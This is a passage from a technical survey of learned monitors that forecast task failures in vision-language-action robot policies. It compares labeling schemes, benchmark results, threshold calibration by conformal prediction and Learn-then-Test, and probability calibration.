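Podolinsky and colleagues designed their probe, VLA-TuG, to forecast failures. It reads one layer of the policy's backbone, the eighteenth in π0.5 or the sixteenth in GR00T N1.7. At each policy step, it separately averages the vectors for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages into a vector e_t of 6,144 numbers.

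An LSTM with 256 hidden units turns the vectors so far into a summary, u_t = LSTM(e_1, …, e_t). Three small networks, called heads, use this summary:

s_t = σ(g_s(u_t))

m_t = softmax(g_m(u_t))

c_t = g_c(u_t)

Here s_t is the failure score, and m_t gives a probability for each of ten types of failure, such as a failed grasp or a wrong destination. c_t is trained to match a text embedding of what the robot is doing, such as "reaching for mug". The embedding comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The training loss is the sum of the three heads' losses, with equal weights.

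The score head resembles SAFE-LSTM, and the two methods differ mainly in how they label failed rollouts for training. Podolinsky and colleagues compared four ways to label them. The table shows how each would label a 60-step rollout in which failure begins at step 30, using the six-step window (2.4 seconds) that they chose for GR00T on LIBERO. All four label every step of a successful rollout as normal.

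| Labeling | Steps labeled as failure | Steps labeled as normal | Steps left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 1–60 | none | none |
| Before onset | 1–30 | none | 31–60 |
| Around onset | 24–30 | 1–23 | 31–60 |
| After onset | 24–60 | 1–23 | none |

In VLA-TuG, Podolinsky and colleagues use the before-onset labels because they want the probe to learn what precedes a failure. They leave out the steps after onset because labeling them as normal would train the probe not to flag attempts that have visibly failed.

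Before-onset labels still mark the start of a failed rollout as a failure, even if the robot hasn't done anything wrong yet. SAFE does the same, and Ma and colleagues criticise it for adding noise to the training data. Around-onset labels would avoid this, but they did worse in the tests. The table gives the early-detection area on unseen tasks; chance is about 20.

| Labeling | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new task | LIBERO-X, new combination | LIBERO-X, new skill |
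|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before onset | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Whole run | 52.0 | 43.8 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Around onset | 45.4 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| After onset | 50.2 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

The choice of labels matters most when the test tasks differ most from the training tasks. On new skills, detectors trained on before-onset labels scored 17 points higher than those trained on whole-run labels, with standard deviations of 7 and 4 points respectively across the eight held-out skills. On LIBERO-10, the differences on unseen tasks are smaller than the variation between splits.

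These results fit Podolinsky and colleagues' explanation, but rollout length could also account for some of them. Attempts on LIBERO-X could last up to 60 seconds, so a failure that begins at 5.8 seconds can leave about 90 percent of the rollout after the onset. If successful rollouts end as soon as the robot finishes, as they do on LIBERO, most of the late steps in the training data come from failures. A probe trained on this data can learn to raise its score as time passes.

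VLA-TuG has a constant threshold, so a score that keeps rising would eventually trigger alarms in successful rollouts too. Cutting failed rollouts at the onset removes the incentive for the score to rise over time. With after-onset labels, the area under the curve on LIBERO-X dropped from about 68 to between 24 and 31, even on tasks the probe had trained on, as we would expect if time were part of the problem. Repeating the comparison with a threshold that changes during the rollout would help separate the two explanations.

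The other two heads don't seem to improve detection. The probe's average area on the five unseen settings was 47.5 without them and 44.3 with them, a difference within the variation between splits.

The head that predicts the failure type is meant to help choose a correction. On LIBERO-X, Podolinsky and colleagues merged rare types until seven remained, so guessing would be right 14 percent of the time. At the first alarm, the probe was right 26 percent of the time on new tasks, 23 percent on new combinations and 20 percent on new skills, averaged over the types. At the true onset, it was right 30 to 31 percent of the time. The failure type is therefore harder to identify when the alarm comes early, because there is less evidence of what is going wrong.

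### How far to trust the onset labels

The Gemini model chose each onset in two steps. It estimated the type and time of the failure from the whole video, then used a slowed clip to narrow the time to a single frame. If the robot behaved sensibly but was too slow, the onset was the end of the rollout.

Errors in these labels would affect both the training and evaluation of VLA-TuG. If Gemini tended to place onsets too late, the probe would train on steps in which the failure was already visible. Alarms during those steps would also count as early, so a probe that only detected visible failures could appear to predict them.

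Moving every labeled onset later by up to two seconds hardly affected the comparison on LIBERO-X, but it mattered more on LIBERO-10 with π0.5. There, a two-second shift raised VLA-TuG's area from 47.9 to 55.4 and STAC's from 36.4 to 53.2, shrinking VLA-TuG's lead from more than 11 points to about 2. Many of STAC's alarms must have come within two seconds after the labeled onset. Small labeling errors could therefore determine whether the probe shows a substantial advantage over an output-based monitor in this setting.

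Moving every onset earlier, say by one second, would be a more useful test for an operator, because only alarms that left at least a second to react would count.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* offers some evidence that a model can place onsets reasonably well. GPT-5.2 labeled the onsets, and four machine learning researchers checked its labels on 76 failed rollouts. They agreed with 91 percent of the labels, and all four agreed on 75 percent of the rollouts. But they saw each label before judging it and could accept small timing differences, so the result rules out large errors in most rollouts but not errors of a second or so.

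### Finding the decisive moment from whole-run labels

The method in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* trains without labels marking when a failure begins. It assumes that a failed rollout contains at least one moment that indicates failure, and the probe learns to identify it. The probe reads activations from the policy's action tokens or action head, averaged over short windows of four to eight steps. An LSTM turns them into a score between 0 and 1.

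The first part of the loss compares a failed rollout with a successful one, using only the highest score in each:

L_inter = max(0, m − max_t s_t(failed) + max_t s_t(successful))

The margin m is 1. This loss raises the peak score of the failed rollout and lowers that of the successful one. Unlike the SAFE losses, it doesn't force the probe to give high scores to the normal opening of a failed attempt.

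The second part estimates the onset as t*, the step at which the score of a failed rollout rises most, and separates the scores on either side:

L_intra = max(0, m′ − average score from t* onwards + average score before t*)

Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7. The largest rise is at the fourth step. The scores average 0.13 before that step and 0.75 from it onwards. The difference of 0.62 exceeds a margin of 0.5, so the loss is zero. Training uses only L_inter for the first 50 passes through the data, because the largest rise means little until the scores have begun to separate failures from successes.

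The tests covered LIBERO-10, a second simulation benchmark called VLABench, and a real robot arm with two sets of four tasks, one with cubes and one with kitchen objects. The table shows balanced accuracy on unseen tasks, in percent.

| Setting | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 68.6 | 77.5 | 83.4 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 60.9 | 80.1 | 89.2 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 48.4 | 64.1 | 71.3 |
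| π0.5, real cubes | 71.4 | 79.7 | 91.4 |
| π0.5, real kitchen | 59.5 | 87.8 | 97.2 |

The real-robot results are much better than those in the *SAFE* experiments, possibly because the tasks are more alike. Nearly all involve putting an object into or onto something. On VLABench, cosine nearest neighbours reached 70.4 percent, almost as high as Hide-and-Seek's score.

Balanced accuracy counts an alarm at any point in a failed rollout, so these figures don't show whether the alarms came in time. For the failures it caught on LIBERO-10, Hide-and-Seek raised its alarm an average of 2 to 8 percent of the rollout's length before the GPT-5.2 onset. In a 26-second rollout, that would give half a second to two seconds of warning. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after the onset on average in three of four tests. With OpenVLA on unseen tasks, they were late by an average of 27 percent of the rollout's length,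 or about seven seconds in a 26-second rollout.

A monitor that only detected unusually long attempts would raise the alarm late, so Hide-and-Seek's early alarms suggest that it uses more than elapsed time. But the average alarm time can be early even if some alarms come late. The share of failures detected before their onset would be more informative.

One experiment replaced the estimated onset in the loss with the one from GPT-5.2, which should have helped a lot if exact times mattered much. For OpenVLA, balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was 83.6 percent with the GPT-5.2 onsets and 83.4 percent with the estimated ones. For π0, it was 92.4 and 89.2 percent. A suitable loss therefore seems to recover most of the benefit of onset labels, at least on LIBERO-10.

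The gain over ordinary whole-run labels is harder to judge. Accuracy fell by about 19 points when the researchers gave every step its run's label and trained a similar probe with a margin loss. But SAFE-MLP, which also learns from whole-run labels, trailed by only 6 to 9 points on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, so the margin loss may have worked badly with such labels.

### Labeling a few uncertain rollouts

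In FailureSpot, by Ma and colleagues, people label the steps of only a few carefully chosen rollouts. The method first trains a probe on rough labels computed from the robot's planned actions. At each step, it measures how much the new action chunk disagrees with the previous one, the average size of the actions in the chunk, and the average size of those the robot will execute. The rough label is a weighted sum of these measurements and their moving averages, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The probe learns to predict this label from the policy's activations.

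The next stage looks for rollouts in which the probe is unsure. If p_t is the predicted failure probability at step t, the uncertainty of a rollout with T steps is

U = (1/T) Σ_t [ −p_t log p_t − (1 − p_t) log(1 − p_t) ]

A step with p_t = 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with p_t = 0.95 adds 0.20. People then label the most uncertain 15 percent of the rollouts frame by frame, and the probe trains further on those labels. If the robot makes a mistake, recovers and succeeds, only the steps between the mistake and the recovery count as failing. An alarm during that period is therefore correct, but a false-positive rate based on whole rollouts would count it as a false alarm.

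Ma and colleagues tested three policies on LIBERO-10, using rollouts from three tasks for training and from seven unseen tasks for testing. The human labels covered only about 13 to 23 rollouts, depending on how the 15 percent is counted. The table gives AUROC on the unseen tasks in percent, first for whole rollouts and then for single steps.

| Method | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
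| SAFE-MLP | 67.7 / 76.6 | 69.5 / 81.9 | 54.5 / 64.7 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 63.2 / 70.0 | 73.4 / 65.2 | 57.2 / 67.7 |
| STAC-Single | 64.2 / 64.2 | 73.3 / 83.9 | – |
| LogpZO | 67.3 / 69.8 | 81.1 / 74.5 | 54.8 / 63.4 |
| ActProbe | 69.5 / 55.4 | – | 58.5 / 64.6 |
| FailureSpot-MLP | 81.8 / 90.5 | 82.6 / 85.8 | 50.3 / 63.0 |
| FailureSpot-LSTM | 78.6 / 84.3 | 78.3 / 84.4 | 56.1 / 66.5 |

FailureSpot is far ahead for π0. For π0-FAST, it beats STAC-Single, which needs no training, by only about two points on single steps. For OpenVLA, it is no better than SAFE. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA has no overlapping plans to compare.

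The rough labels can also miss common failures. Ma and colleagues say that very small actions can indicate a frozen robot and very large ones a robot out of control, but a weighted sum can't count both as signs of failure. If larger actions raise the total, a frozen robot has a low total, and OpenVLA often fails by freezing. π0 often fails by repeating the same grasp, which also keeps the total low because the robot's plans stay consistent.

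This may explain why training on the rough labels alone worked so badly for π0. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 30.7 percent for single steps on unseen tasks, so it mostly ranked the steps backwards. The AUROC was 73.3 percent for π0-FAST, which tends to swing the arm wildly.

Even so, training on the rough labels first helped. For π0, the full method reached 90.5 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for a probe trained on step labels alone and 80.1 percent when starting from whole-run labels. The choice of rollouts to label also mattered, since labeling random ones gave 78.3 percent. The rough labels may help the probe pick out features related to movement, and a few human labels can then correct how it uses them.

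Ma and colleagues' FailureSpot labels the steps before a failure as normal, while Podolinsky and colleagues' VLA-TuG labels them as failing. Each choice suits the team's own measure. When Podolinsky and colleagues re-implemented FailureSpot and counted only alarms up to the onset of failure, it performed close to chance on LIBERO-X. Ma and colleagues report that, at FailureSpot's most accurate setting, the average alarm came before the average onset, but these averages don't show how many failures it caught in time.

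### Handing over to an expert

An early alarm is useful only if someone or something can then improve the outcome. The clearest test of this is the LIBERO-Goal experiment by Huang, Gu and colleagues, described earlier, in which VLAConf could hand control to an expert policy once per rollout, for at most four action chunks. The expert alone succeeded in 97.7 percent of rollouts.

The table compares several ways of deciding when to hand over. The last column is the number of successes beyond the 266 that π0.5 achieved in 300 rollouts without help.

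| Trigger | Rollouts with help | Success rate | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAConf | 30 | 94.7% | 18 |
| DeepSVDD | 30 | 93.0% | 13 |
| Fixed time | 27 | 91.0% | 7 |
| Random | 27 | 89.7% | 3 |
| VLAConf | 90 | 92.0% | 10 |
| Fixed time | 82 | 94.0% | 16 |
| Random | 83 | 89.0% | 1 |
| Always | 300 | 92.3% | 11 |

With about 30 handoffs, VLAConf did much better than random selection, so it found rollouts in which help was useful. Its advantage over handing off at a fixed time is less certain, because the 95 percent intervals for their success rates overlap. A fixed time can be a sensible trigger because, if it is late enough, only slow rollouts are still running, and many of those are in trouble.

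However, Huang, Gu and colleagues describe the VLAConf experiment as a retrospective analysis because they chose the rollouts after the fact. They first ran all 300 without help, ranked them by the highest risk score in the complete rollout, and selected the top 10, 20 or 30 percent. They didn't use the outcomes to select rollouts, but a rollout's highest score and its rank among the others aren't available while it is still running. A working robot would need a threshold set in advance, which might trigger too often or too rarely.

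More handoffs did not always produce more successes. With VLAConf, 90 handoffs produced fewer extra successes than 30, and handing off in every rollout produced only 11 extra successes. Some of this may be chance, but handoffs can also do harm, because the expert may leave the arm in a position from which π0.5 struggles to continue, even in a rollout that was going well.

Whether an alarm helps overall therefore depends on both its rescues and its interruptions. Let p be the policy's failure rate, a the share of failures caught in time and r the share of those that the intervention rescues. Let b be the share of successful rollouts interrupted and d the share of those that the interruption spoils. The change in success rate is

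p·a·r − (1 − p)·b·d

Suppose the policy fails 10 percent of the time, the monitor catches half of those failures in time, and intervening rescues 60 percent of the ones it catches. This raises the success rate by 3 percentage points. If the monitor also interrupts 20 percent of the runs that would have succeeded, and a tenth of those interrupted runs then fail, the loss is 1.8 points and the net gain is 1.2. If a fifth of them fail, the loss is 3.6 points and the robot would do better without the monitor.

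### Corrections triggered by a probe

When no expert is available, the robot has to correct itself, as Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrate with VLA-TuG. An alarm pauses the policy, and the predicted type of failure determines the correction. In simulation, if the probe predicts a wrong destination or a bad placement, a program moves the gripper a short distance towards the right place. If it predicts a failed grasp, the program moves the gripper sideways. For any other type of failure, the policy replans from the robot's current position.

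In one example, GR00T has to put a bowl in the left compartment of a drainer but would have dropped it in the right-hand one. After an alarm and a nudge to the left, it succeeds. On the real robot, a similar correction lets the gripper pick up a mushroom that it would otherwise have missed.

These are demonstrations without measured success rates. The paper's abstract says that the steering improves task success, but its list of limitations says that the steering was not evaluated. A few chosen examples can't show how often steering prevents a failure or causes one. On new tasks, the type of correction would also often be wrong, because the probe rarely identified the type of failure there.

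*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports a measured gain from using the failure score to choose actions rather than to raise an alarm. At every decision, π0 proposes several action chunks and the robot executes the one with the lowest score. On held-out LIBERO-10 rollouts, this raised the success rate from 83.4 to 87.4 percent. Clearly distinguishing such a modest gain from chance would take about 600 rollouts of each version, so the test was too small if it used the same 255 rollouts as the paper's other LIBERO-10 tests.

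The best evidence for recovery triggered by internal signals comes from Tan, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *RL²-VLA*. Their system uses SAFE to decide when to change how a frozen policy generates its actions. They first train a small second policy by reinforcement learning, using the recorded data on which the main policy was fine-tuned. It takes activations from the main policy's action expert as input. When SAFE predicts a failure, the system generates actions by following a weighted average of the two policies' denoising directions:

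v = (1 − w)·v_main + w·v_second

where w sets the influence of the second policy. This produces more varied candidate actions, and a separate verifier chooses among them. When SAFE predicts success, the main policy acts alone.

Tan and colleagues justify switching the correction on and off with an experiment on recorded robot data. They compared π0's actions with the demonstrated ones and selected the 1,024 moments with the largest errors and the 1,024 with the smallest. They then generated more candidate actions and kept the one closest to the demonstration. Adding the second policy reduced the error most where π0 had been far off, but did worse than rewording the instruction where π0 had been accurate.

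This is almost bound to happen, since actions that already match the demonstration leave little room for improvement. The experiment also sorted the moments by their known error, which a robot can't do while working. It supports the idea of correcting only when necessary, but it doesn't test whether SAFE identifies the right moments.

The full system improved success rates on unfamiliar simulated tasks by up to 17.3 points over the strongest alternative. On a real arm, the average gain was 17.5 points. These gains reflect the second policy and the verifier as well as the alarm, so they can't all be credited to SAFE. To isolate the alarm's contribution, we have to compare the system with a version that always applies the correction.

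In one of the real-world tasks, the robot has to put a roll of tape, an object missing from its training data, into a toolbox. When only the instruction is reworded, π0 grasps the tape but often hits the side of the box. When the correction is always on, the arm approaches the tape inaccurately. When SAFE triggers the correction, π0 grasps the tape without help, and the correction starts in time to lift the tape over the side.

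## How thresholds are set and how many alarms are false

Every monitor needs a threshold before it can stop a robot or, as in RL²-VLA, switch on a correction. Most researchers set this threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successful rollouts to limit the false-positive rate.

### Ranking the successful rollouts

The simplest version produces a single constant threshold. The operator sets aside n successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor, called the calibration set, and records the highest score in each. The operator also chooses α, the largest acceptable false-positive rate. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the recorded scores, where

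k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Suppose the highest scores in nine successful rollouts were 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.58 and 0.72, and the target false-alarm rate is 20 percent. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.58. If a tenth successful rollout is run under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top two, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/10.

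This argument works for any score. Even a monitor that output random numbers would meet the target, because the guarantee covers only successful rollouts and doesn't ensure that the monitor catches failures.

The ranking uses one number per rollout, whereas Mahato and Ren applied their threshold to single steps and got 3.32 warnings per clean rollout.

Small calibration sets rule out strict targets. With nine rollouts and a target of 5 percent, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. A 5 percent target needs at least 19 successful rollouts. In the real-robot tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, each run had only 12 to 14, so the lowest possible target was about 7 percent.

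The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. A different set of nine rollouts would give a different threshold, and the true false-positive rate varies across such sets with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 79 rollouts, the standard deviation is about 4 points, but the true rate still exceeds the target almost half the time.

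### A threshold that changes during the rollout

A constant threshold works poorly for SAFE-MLP because its score is a running sum. If the threshold were high enough to avoid false alarms near the end of successful rollouts, the score would rarely cross it near the start. Gu and colleagues therefore use functional conformal prediction, which sets a different threshold for each step.

They split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group gives the average score μ_t at each step and a width w_t, the largest distance from that average once the most extreme rollouts have been removed. For each rollout in the second group, they compute the largest value that (s_t − μ_t)/w_t reaches. They then choose q so that a share 1 − α of these values lie at or below it, and the threshold is

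h_t = μ_t + q·w_t

Suppose the scores of successful rollouts average 2 at step 10, with a width of 1, and 10 at step 50, with a width of 4. If q = 1.5, the thresholds are 3.5 and 16. A score of 5 at step 10 then triggers an alarm, but it would not under a constant threshold of 16. Since each rollout in the second group again contributes a single number, the false-positive limit applies to the whole rollout, not to each step.

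In one test with π0-FAST on LIBERO and a target of 15 percent, SAFE-MLP flagged 40 percent of the failures after the first step. Its score is at most 1 at that point, so a constant threshold low enough to flag as many failures that early would probably have interrupted nearly every success. But the robot had hardly moved, so those alarms must have been based mostly on the scene or the task.

Thresholds that vary with the step number rely on successful rollouts proceeding at similar speeds. If altered conditions slow the robot down, it may still be reaching for an object at a step by which it had already grasped the object in the calibration rollouts. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant threshold for this reason.

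### Why a new task breaks the guarantee

Both methods assume that the calibration rollouts and the new successful rollout are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Under this assumption, the new rollout's score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. If the new rollout comes from a different task, its score may tend to be higher or lower than the calibration scores.

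Suppose successful rollouts on a new task score 0.25 higher than those in the example, perhaps because the objects look unfamiliar. The nine scores would run from 0.37 to 0.97, and four would exceed the threshold of 0.58. The false-positive rate would be about 44 percent instead of 20. If the new task lowered the scores, the detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more failures.

Gu and colleagues set SAFE's thresholds using successful rollouts from seen tasks and tested them on unseen tasks. In the single split they plotted, the false-positive rate was close to the target for OpenVLA on LIBERO and for π0 on SimplerEnv. It was above the target on the other three benchmarks, and no baseline met the target consistently either.

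*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that successful rollouts score similarly on seen and unseen tasks, so exchangeability holds approximately and the thresholds work well in practice. This may be true when the tasks are alike, but an operator can check whether the scores are similar only by collecting successful rollouts on the new task, and could then use those rollouts to set a new threshold.

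Rajaprakash and colleagues add altered scenes and instructions to the calibration set, but this helps only with changes similar to the ones they included. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) studies another option, which is to keep updating the monitor while the robot is in use.

### Testing two error rates together

A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any false-positive target, so Podolinsky and colleagues also want a guarantee on the share of failures it catches. They use Learn-then-Test, a general method for choosing settings that meet several targets at once. The operator chooses a maximum false-positive rate α and a minimum early true-positive rate β, the share of failures flagged at or before their onset.

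The method tests 181 thresholds. For each one, it calculates how likely calibration results at least as good as those observed would be if the threshold violated at least one of the targets. Suppose the target is a false-positive rate of at most 20 percent, and a threshold causes 6 false alarms in 80 successful rollouts. If its true rate were 20 percent, we would expect 16 false alarms, and the probability of 6 or fewer would be 0.0018.

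Trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so each one has to pass a strict test. Podolinsky and colleagues allow a 10 percent chance of error overall and divide it among 40 starting points in the search, which leaves 0.25 percent for each. Six false alarms pass this test, but seven do not, because the probability of a lucky result rises to 0.53 percent. To certify a false-alarm rate of at most 20 percent, the observed rate must therefore be 7.5 percent or less.

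Early detection has a similar margin. To certify a target of 35 percent with 100 failed rollouts, a threshold has to catch about half of the failures in time. The same threshold must pass both tests. If several do, the method picks the one that catches the most failures in time, and if none does, it certifies none.

If the rollouts are exchangeable, a threshold chosen this way has at least a 90 percent chance of meeting both targets. This guarantee is stronger than a conformal threshold's, which holds only on average, but it requires more data, including failures with labeled onsets. Even zero false alarms in 12 successful rollouts would not certify a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, because a monitor with that rate would raise no false alarms with probability 0.7¹² ≈ 0.014.

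### The results of 14 runs

Podolinsky and colleagues compared these methods on their probe, VLA-TuG, in 14 runs on LIBERO-X. Each run had 66 to 90 successful rollouts and 92 to 120 failed ones for setting the threshold. For each false-positive target, they gave Learn-then-Test the highest early-detection target it could certify in at least half of the runs.

The table shows the share of runs in which each target held. The figures for Learn-then-Test cover only the runs it certified.

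| False-positive target | Single threshold, seen | Single threshold, unseen | Early-detection target | Runs certified | Certified false-positive target, unseen | Certified early-detection target, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 50% | – | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 57% | 14% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% |
| 20% | 57% | 21% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% |
| 25% | 57% | 7% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% |
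| 30% | 57% | 0% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% |
| 40% | 64% | 0% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 71% | 0% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% |

On seen tasks, Learn-then-Test met both of its targets in every certified run, while the single conformal threshold met its target in 57 to 71 percent of runs. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since the conformal guarantee applies to the average rather than to each run, although Podolinsky and colleagues present it as a weakness of the conformal threshold. The average false-positive rate on seen tasks was 19.2 percent for a target of 20 percent, and it never exceeded any target by more than 0.1 percentage points.

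The conformal guarantee did not hold on unseen tasks. With target false-positive rates of 15 percent or more, the single threshold met its target in at most 21 percent of runs. The actual rate averaged 37 percent for a target of 20 percent, and 79 percent for a target of 50 percent. SAFE's changing threshold did little better, meeting these targets in at most 29 percent of runs.

Learn-then-Test met its false-positive target on unseen tasks in 40 to 86 percent of the runs it certified. It did not certify 4 to 7 of the 14 runs when the target was 15 percent or more, and it certified none when the target was 10 percent.

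Most of Learn-then-Test's advantage on unseen tasks seems to come from its safety margin. The next table compares it with a single conformal threshold that has a stricter target.

| Method and false-positive target | False positives, seen | Failures caught early, seen | False positives, unseen | Failures caught early, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
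| Single threshold, 10% | 9.3% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Learn-then-Test, 30% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| Single threshold, 15% | 14.2% | 64.8% | 25.8% | 50.7% |

The results are nearly the same, so an operator could get similar behaviour on new tasks by halving the conformal target. Learn-then-Test adds a limit on missed failures and returns no threshold when the probe cannot meet the requested rates. Neither method has a formal guarantee on new tasks. The percentages for unseen tasks are rough because three of the runs shared one set of unseen tasks and another three shared a second set.

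### How often an alarm is right

A false-positive rate of 15 percent does not mean that 15 percent of alarms are false. The share of alarms that are right also depends on how often the policy fails. If π is the share of rollouts that fail, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, then

P(failure | alarm) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of failures and flags 15 percent of successes. If 10 percent of rollouts fail, 1,000 rollouts contain 100 failures and 900 successes. The monitor flags 80 of the failures and 135 of the successes, so only 80 of its 215 alarms, or 37 percent, are right. If half of the 1,000 rollouts fail instead, it flags 400 failures and 75 successes, and 84 percent of its alarms are right.

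The monitor's balanced accuracy is 82.5 percent in both cases. But an operator who sees that nearly two-thirds of the alarms are false may start to ignore them. When 10 percent of rollouts fail, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 9 percent for half of the alarms to be correct. As policies fail less often, monitors will need lower false-positive rates to keep the same share of alarms correct.

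Podolinsky and colleagues put the two rates that Learn-then-Test certifies into the same formula to get a lower limit on how often an alarm is right. The limit was between 58 and 71 percent, depending on the targets. It held in every certified run on seen tasks and in 70 to 100 percent of certified runs on unseen tasks.

These limits depend heavily on how often the policy failed. On LIBERO-X, 58 percent of rollouts failed, so an alarm on every rollout would have been right 58 percent of the time, and the lowest limit is no better than that. The highest limit, 71 percent, came from certifying a false-positive rate of 20 percent and early detection of 35 percent. For a policy that fails in 10 percent of rollouts, the same two rates would give a limit of only 16 percent. The actual rates were usually better than the certified ones, so the alarms on LIBERO-X were right more often than the limits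 suggest.

### Turning a score into a probability

Some monitors output a probability of success instead of a yes-or-no alarm, so the operator can set the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed failure is ten times as bad as a needless stop, and stopping prevents the harm, the robot should stop whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. This works only if the probabilities are accurate.

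VLAConf gets its probabilities from Platt scaling, which uses two fitted numbers, a and b, to convert a raw score u:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(a·u − b))

If a = 2 and b = 3, scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 become probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12.

For policies that output action tokens, Zollo and Zemel propose fitting separate values of a and b for each dimension of the action. A policy may be overconfident about the gripper and underconfident about the arm's height, and one pair of values could not correct both. The fitting changes only the reported confidence, not the robot's actions.

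The most common check on such probabilities is the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted and actual success rates:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k/N)·|p̄_k − ȳ_k|

Here n_k is the number of rollouts in bin k, N is the total, p̄_k is the average prediction in the bin and ȳ_k is the share of its rollouts that succeeded. Suppose a monitor predicts 0.9 for 60 rollouts, of which 57 succeed, and 0.5 for 40 rollouts, of which 16 succeed. The actual success rates are 0.95 and 0.40, so the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

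A monitor that always predicted the overall success rate of 0.73 would have zero calibration error but a worse Brier score than the first monitor, 0.197 (0.73 × 0.27) compared with 0.130.

The two parts of the Brier score show why. If η is the actual success rate among rollouts that receive the prediction p, then

Brier score = average of (p − η)² + average of η(1 − η)

The first part measures calibration, and the second measures how mixed the outcomes are among rollouts with the same prediction. In the example, the useful monitor scores 0.0055 + 0.1245 = 0.13, while the constant one scores 0 + 0.197 = 0.197.

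The same thing happened when Huang, Gu and colleagues tested π0.5 on LIBERO. Always predicting the average success rate gave the lowest calibration error of the four methods, 0.017, even though its AUROC was 0.5, which is chance level. VLAConf, which ranked the rollouts best, had the highest calibration error, 0.062.

### Learning from the next prediction

Platt scaling corrects a score after a monitor has produced it. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, instead train the monitor to predict the probability of success at every step. They extend the Brier score to unfinished rollouts:

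BS(t) = average of (f(h_t) − y)²

where h_t is everything the monitor has received up to step t, f(h_t) is its predicted probability of success, and y is 1 if the rollout eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The prediction that minimises this score is the true probability of success given h_t. In reinforcement learning, this is called the value function, when the only reward is 1 for success. Methods for learning value functions can therefore train a failure monitor too.

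SAFE trains every step to predict the final outcome. Temporal-difference learning trains each step to predict the monitor's own estimate at the next step, and only the last step to predict the outcome. For a rollout of T steps, the loss is

L = Σ_{t<T} (f(h_t) − f⁻(h_{t+1}))² + (f(h_T) − y)²

where f⁻ is a copy of the network that changes only occasionally, which keeps the targets stable.

Suppose ten training rollouts reach a firm grasp on a mug, and eight of them succeed. One of the two failures started from an arm position that no other rollout shared. If the monitor learns from final outcomes, it will predict failure from that position, because the only example failed. With temporal-difference learning, it predicts about an 80 percent chance of success, because the position led to a grasp from which 80 percent of rollouts succeeded. This works only if the grasps look alike in the network's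 input and if how the robot reached the grasp doesn't affect its chance of success afterward.

The method should also help when the normal opening of a failed rollout is labeled as a failure. If a robot drops a pot halfway through, the predicted chance of success should stay high until shortly before the drop.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained recurrent networks in both ways, on SAFE's activations and on the probabilities of the policy's action tokens. They tested four policies, including UniVLA, which also outputs action tokens, and averaged the results over 21 splits of the tasks. The table gives the Brier score and then the AUROC in percent on unseen tasks. The last column gives the approximate Brier score for always predicting the policy's average success rate.

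| Setting | Activations, final outcome | Activations, temporal difference | Tokens, final outcome | Tokens, temporal difference | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.255 / 69.0 | 0.218 / 65.1 | 0.206 / 72.3 | 0.197 / 72.7 | 0.25 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.162 / 68.1 | 0.100 / 64.3 | 0.152 / 54.4 | 0.107 / 70.2 | 0.09 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.148 / 85.9 | 0.163 / 85.5 | 0.158 / 82.5 | 0.141 / 83.4 | 0.24 |
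| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.172 / 65.0 | 0.097 / 82.9 | – | – | 0.15 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX | 0.213 / 70.0 | 0.153 / 70.8 | 0.344 / 67.1 | 0.192 / 73.0 | 0.25 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka | 0.288 / 56.7 | 0.215 / 68.4 | 0.243 / 53.3 | 0.228 / 57.4 | 0.25 |

Temporal-difference learning improved the Brier score in ten of the eleven comparisons. The two real-robot results are the most convincing because all rollouts of a task had the same length, so the monitor could not benefit from failures taking longer. On the Franka arm, the activation probe went from worse than a constant forecast to somewhat better.

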